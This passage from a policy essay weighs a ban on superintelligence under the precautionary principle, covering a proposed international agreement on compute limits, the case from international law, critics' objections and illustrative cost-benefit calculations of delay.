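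The statement is a strong precautionary rule because superintelligence stays prohibited while the evidence is inconclusive. Like the Wingspread statement, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and they must also persuade most scientists and much of the public. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for cases where the ban would do more harm than good. But it applies to only one technology, so a government could follow it and still allow chatbots, medical software and self-driving cars. In this respect it resembles the rule of Taleb and colleagues, which is very strict but covers few activities, though one can support the statement without accepting their claim that ruin is an infinite harm.

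Supporters disagree about what they have signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. Both descriptions fit the text, because the ban would end once developers proved safety but would last indefinitely if they never could.

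Neither condition has a clear test. The statement does not specify who would declare a consensus or how many dissenting scientists would prevent one. It would also be hard to show that a superintelligence is controllable before anyone has built one, so the scientists would have to rely on theory and tests of weaker systems.

Public buy-in is partly a matter of consent, and people might reject even a perfectly safe technology. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a later poll on the website of another campaign, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 per cent supported the prohibition set out in the statement and 9 per cent opposed it. Both polls come from campaigners, and neither shows how people would answer if they had to give up a benefit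 such as a new cancer drug.

### How a ban would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in detail what such a ban would require. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Several existing models exceed it, but people could go on using them.

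Inspectors would look for computer chips, because leading AI models need thousands of expensive ones. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and inspectors would need regular physical access to the known ones.

The draft also bans some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and a limit on computing alone would no longer stop it. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem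 of controlling AI and had agreed on methods that work.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges governments to act against the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. Some steps in their argument are much firmer than others.

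To cover AI, the precautionary principle must apply beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to trade rules on food safety as examples of its wider use. But they also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as part of general international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they also cite, concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. Applying it to AI would extend the law, which a court might refuse to do.

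The principle must also require governments to take precautions, not just permit them to. For this, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 opinion about seabed mining, in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that countries must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". AI might meet that low standard, but the opinion concerned countries that sponsor mining under a particular treaty. On a weaker reading, the principle only helps a country that has restricted AI defend itself against trade complaints, and does not oblige other countries to restrict AI.

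Druzin and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof but concede that this idea lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

Human rights law gives them a stronger basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant says governments must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats". The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a natural disaster, so the threat does not have to come from a person. Companies have no direct duties under these treaties, but governments must regulate them.

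Courts may still ask for more evidence than exists. The committee's explicit support for precaution concerned the environment. The European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" in cases about police protection. In a 2022 decision on rising seas around Australian islands, the committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life.

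Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports much less than the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Governments can usually choose how to protect life, so a country that licensed and inspected AI developers would probably meet its duty without banning anything. The argument may be most useful for forcing a government to justify its inaction before a human rights body.

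### Risks and losses from waiting

Cass Sunstein has long argued that precaution creates risks of its own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which Druzin and colleagues quote, he wrote that the precautionary principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A ban on superintelligence might prevent an AI catastrophe but leave the world less able to stop a pandemic. The draft agreement also allows countries to go beyond sanctions to disrupt a forbidden project, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

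This objection is especially awkward for supporters who rely on maximin, which compares only worst cases. An article in Lawfare recommends a maximin strategy for AI because nobody can fully quantify the risks. But if AI might end in human extinction and a ban might end in nuclear war, both options have a terrible worst case, and maximin gives little guidance. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, says the probabilities may be unknown for AI and calls maximin tempting. Druzin and colleagues use Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", to argue for regulating AI. Sunstein's objection applies to rules that count the danger on only one side.

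Supporters of the *proactionary principle*, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004 as a reply to the precautionary principle, give more weight to the losses from restriction. They highly value the freedom to innovate, count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The principle is nearly the opposite of the Wingspread statement. It works well when people can correct their mistakes, but not when a mistake is ruinous.

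In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about AI. They said that precautionary policies would limit innovation and discourage adoption, and so reduce economic growth and social progress. They accepted rules against actual harms but thought many proposals rested on exaggerated fears. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) similarly recommends regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology in general.

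These critics are right that many uses of AI, such as checking invoices, pose no risk of catastrophe, and that a general precautionary rule would needlessly slow them down. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids most of this criticism because it would not restrict such uses. The critics' case is weaker against a ban on one extreme technology, especially if they propose to wait for proof of harm. Waiting is safe only if governments could still act once they had that proof.

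Delaying superintelligence could mean losing very large benefits. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If, for illustration, superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 3.75 points.

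Someone who thinks a decade of research could halve the chance of extinction should accept the delay in both cases if they put that chance at 10 per cent, and reject it in both if they put it at 0.1 per cent. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that the benefits would arrive immediately and that narrower AI could not provide them. If medical AI allowed under the ban could prevent most of the same deaths, the delay would lead to far fewer deaths.

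### Rivals and the power to enforce

A ban also fails if only some developers stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. By then, the most cautious countries might have lost their influence over how others build superintelligence.

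The most dangerous project might be one that a ban on superintelligence drives into secrecy. Suppose open development carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a secret project, with fewer outside experts to catch its mistakes, carries a 30 per cent chance. If a ban leaves a one in five chance that a secret project succeeds in building superintelligence, the overall risk falls to 6 per cent. If that chance is above one in three, the ban increases the risk. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why supporters of a ban need good evidence that inspectors could find hidden projects.

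To stop secret projects, governments would need broad authority to track chips, enter data centres and question scientists about their work. An official could use the same information to spy on a political opponent or favour a friendly company. The two leading powers would also initially control the council governing the agreement, and either might want to keep restrictions that held back its competitors.

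Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could be abused in this way, but think the alternative is worse. They expect that without it, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a fair reply to critics who expect superintelligence soon. It will not persuade those who think superintelligence is impossible or many decades away, because they would see the new powers as a certain harm, accepted to guard against an unlikely danger.

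### When delay is reversible

The best argument for waiting is that people can usually end a delay but can never reverse ruin. A country that bans superintelligence this year can allow it next year and lose only a year of benefits, but one that builds it and loses control may never get another choice. Acemoglu and Lensman's model relies on a similar difference, because sectors that wait can always switch later, while some that switch cannot go back.

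But if a patient dies during a year's delay and the technology would have saved them, that loss is permanent. A delay could also do irreversible harm by allowing a dictatorship to build superintelligence first. Delay keeps more choices open for humanity as a whole, but not for the people who die in the meantime, and supporters should count those deaths among the policy's harms.

A delay is also reversible only if somebody is able and willing to end it. If a ban prevents scientists from doing the research needed to prove safety, they will never reach the consensus that would lift it. The draft agreement restricts only research that brings superintelligence closer or undermines inspections, but that may include some safety research. A ban should therefore come with funding for the safety work it permits and fixed dates on which governments must justify keeping it.

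The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much future generations count, but much of it depends on facts that people could investigate:

| Question | Waiting is better if | Going ahead is better if |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is ruin? | Superintelligence has a substantial chance of escaping control | The danger is remote, or people could correct the failure |
| What would a delay teach? | Researchers can solve the main safety problems using weaker systems | The problems appear only in more advanced systems |
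| What would a delay cost? | Narrower AI can provide most of the benefits | Many people would die for lack of superintelligence |
| Would rivals stop? | Inspectors can find any project large enough to matter | A small, hidden project could succeed |
| Would the restrictions end? | Independent bodies review them and can lift them | Those who enforce them can keep them indefinitely |

Governments can prepare for either set of answers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to keep as many options open as they can. A register of large chip clusters, for example, would let a government enforce a ban later without committing it to one now. Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures to build trust and transparency between countries. These measures would cost much less than a ban, and governments could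 easily abandon them if superintelligence turned out to be harmless or impossible.
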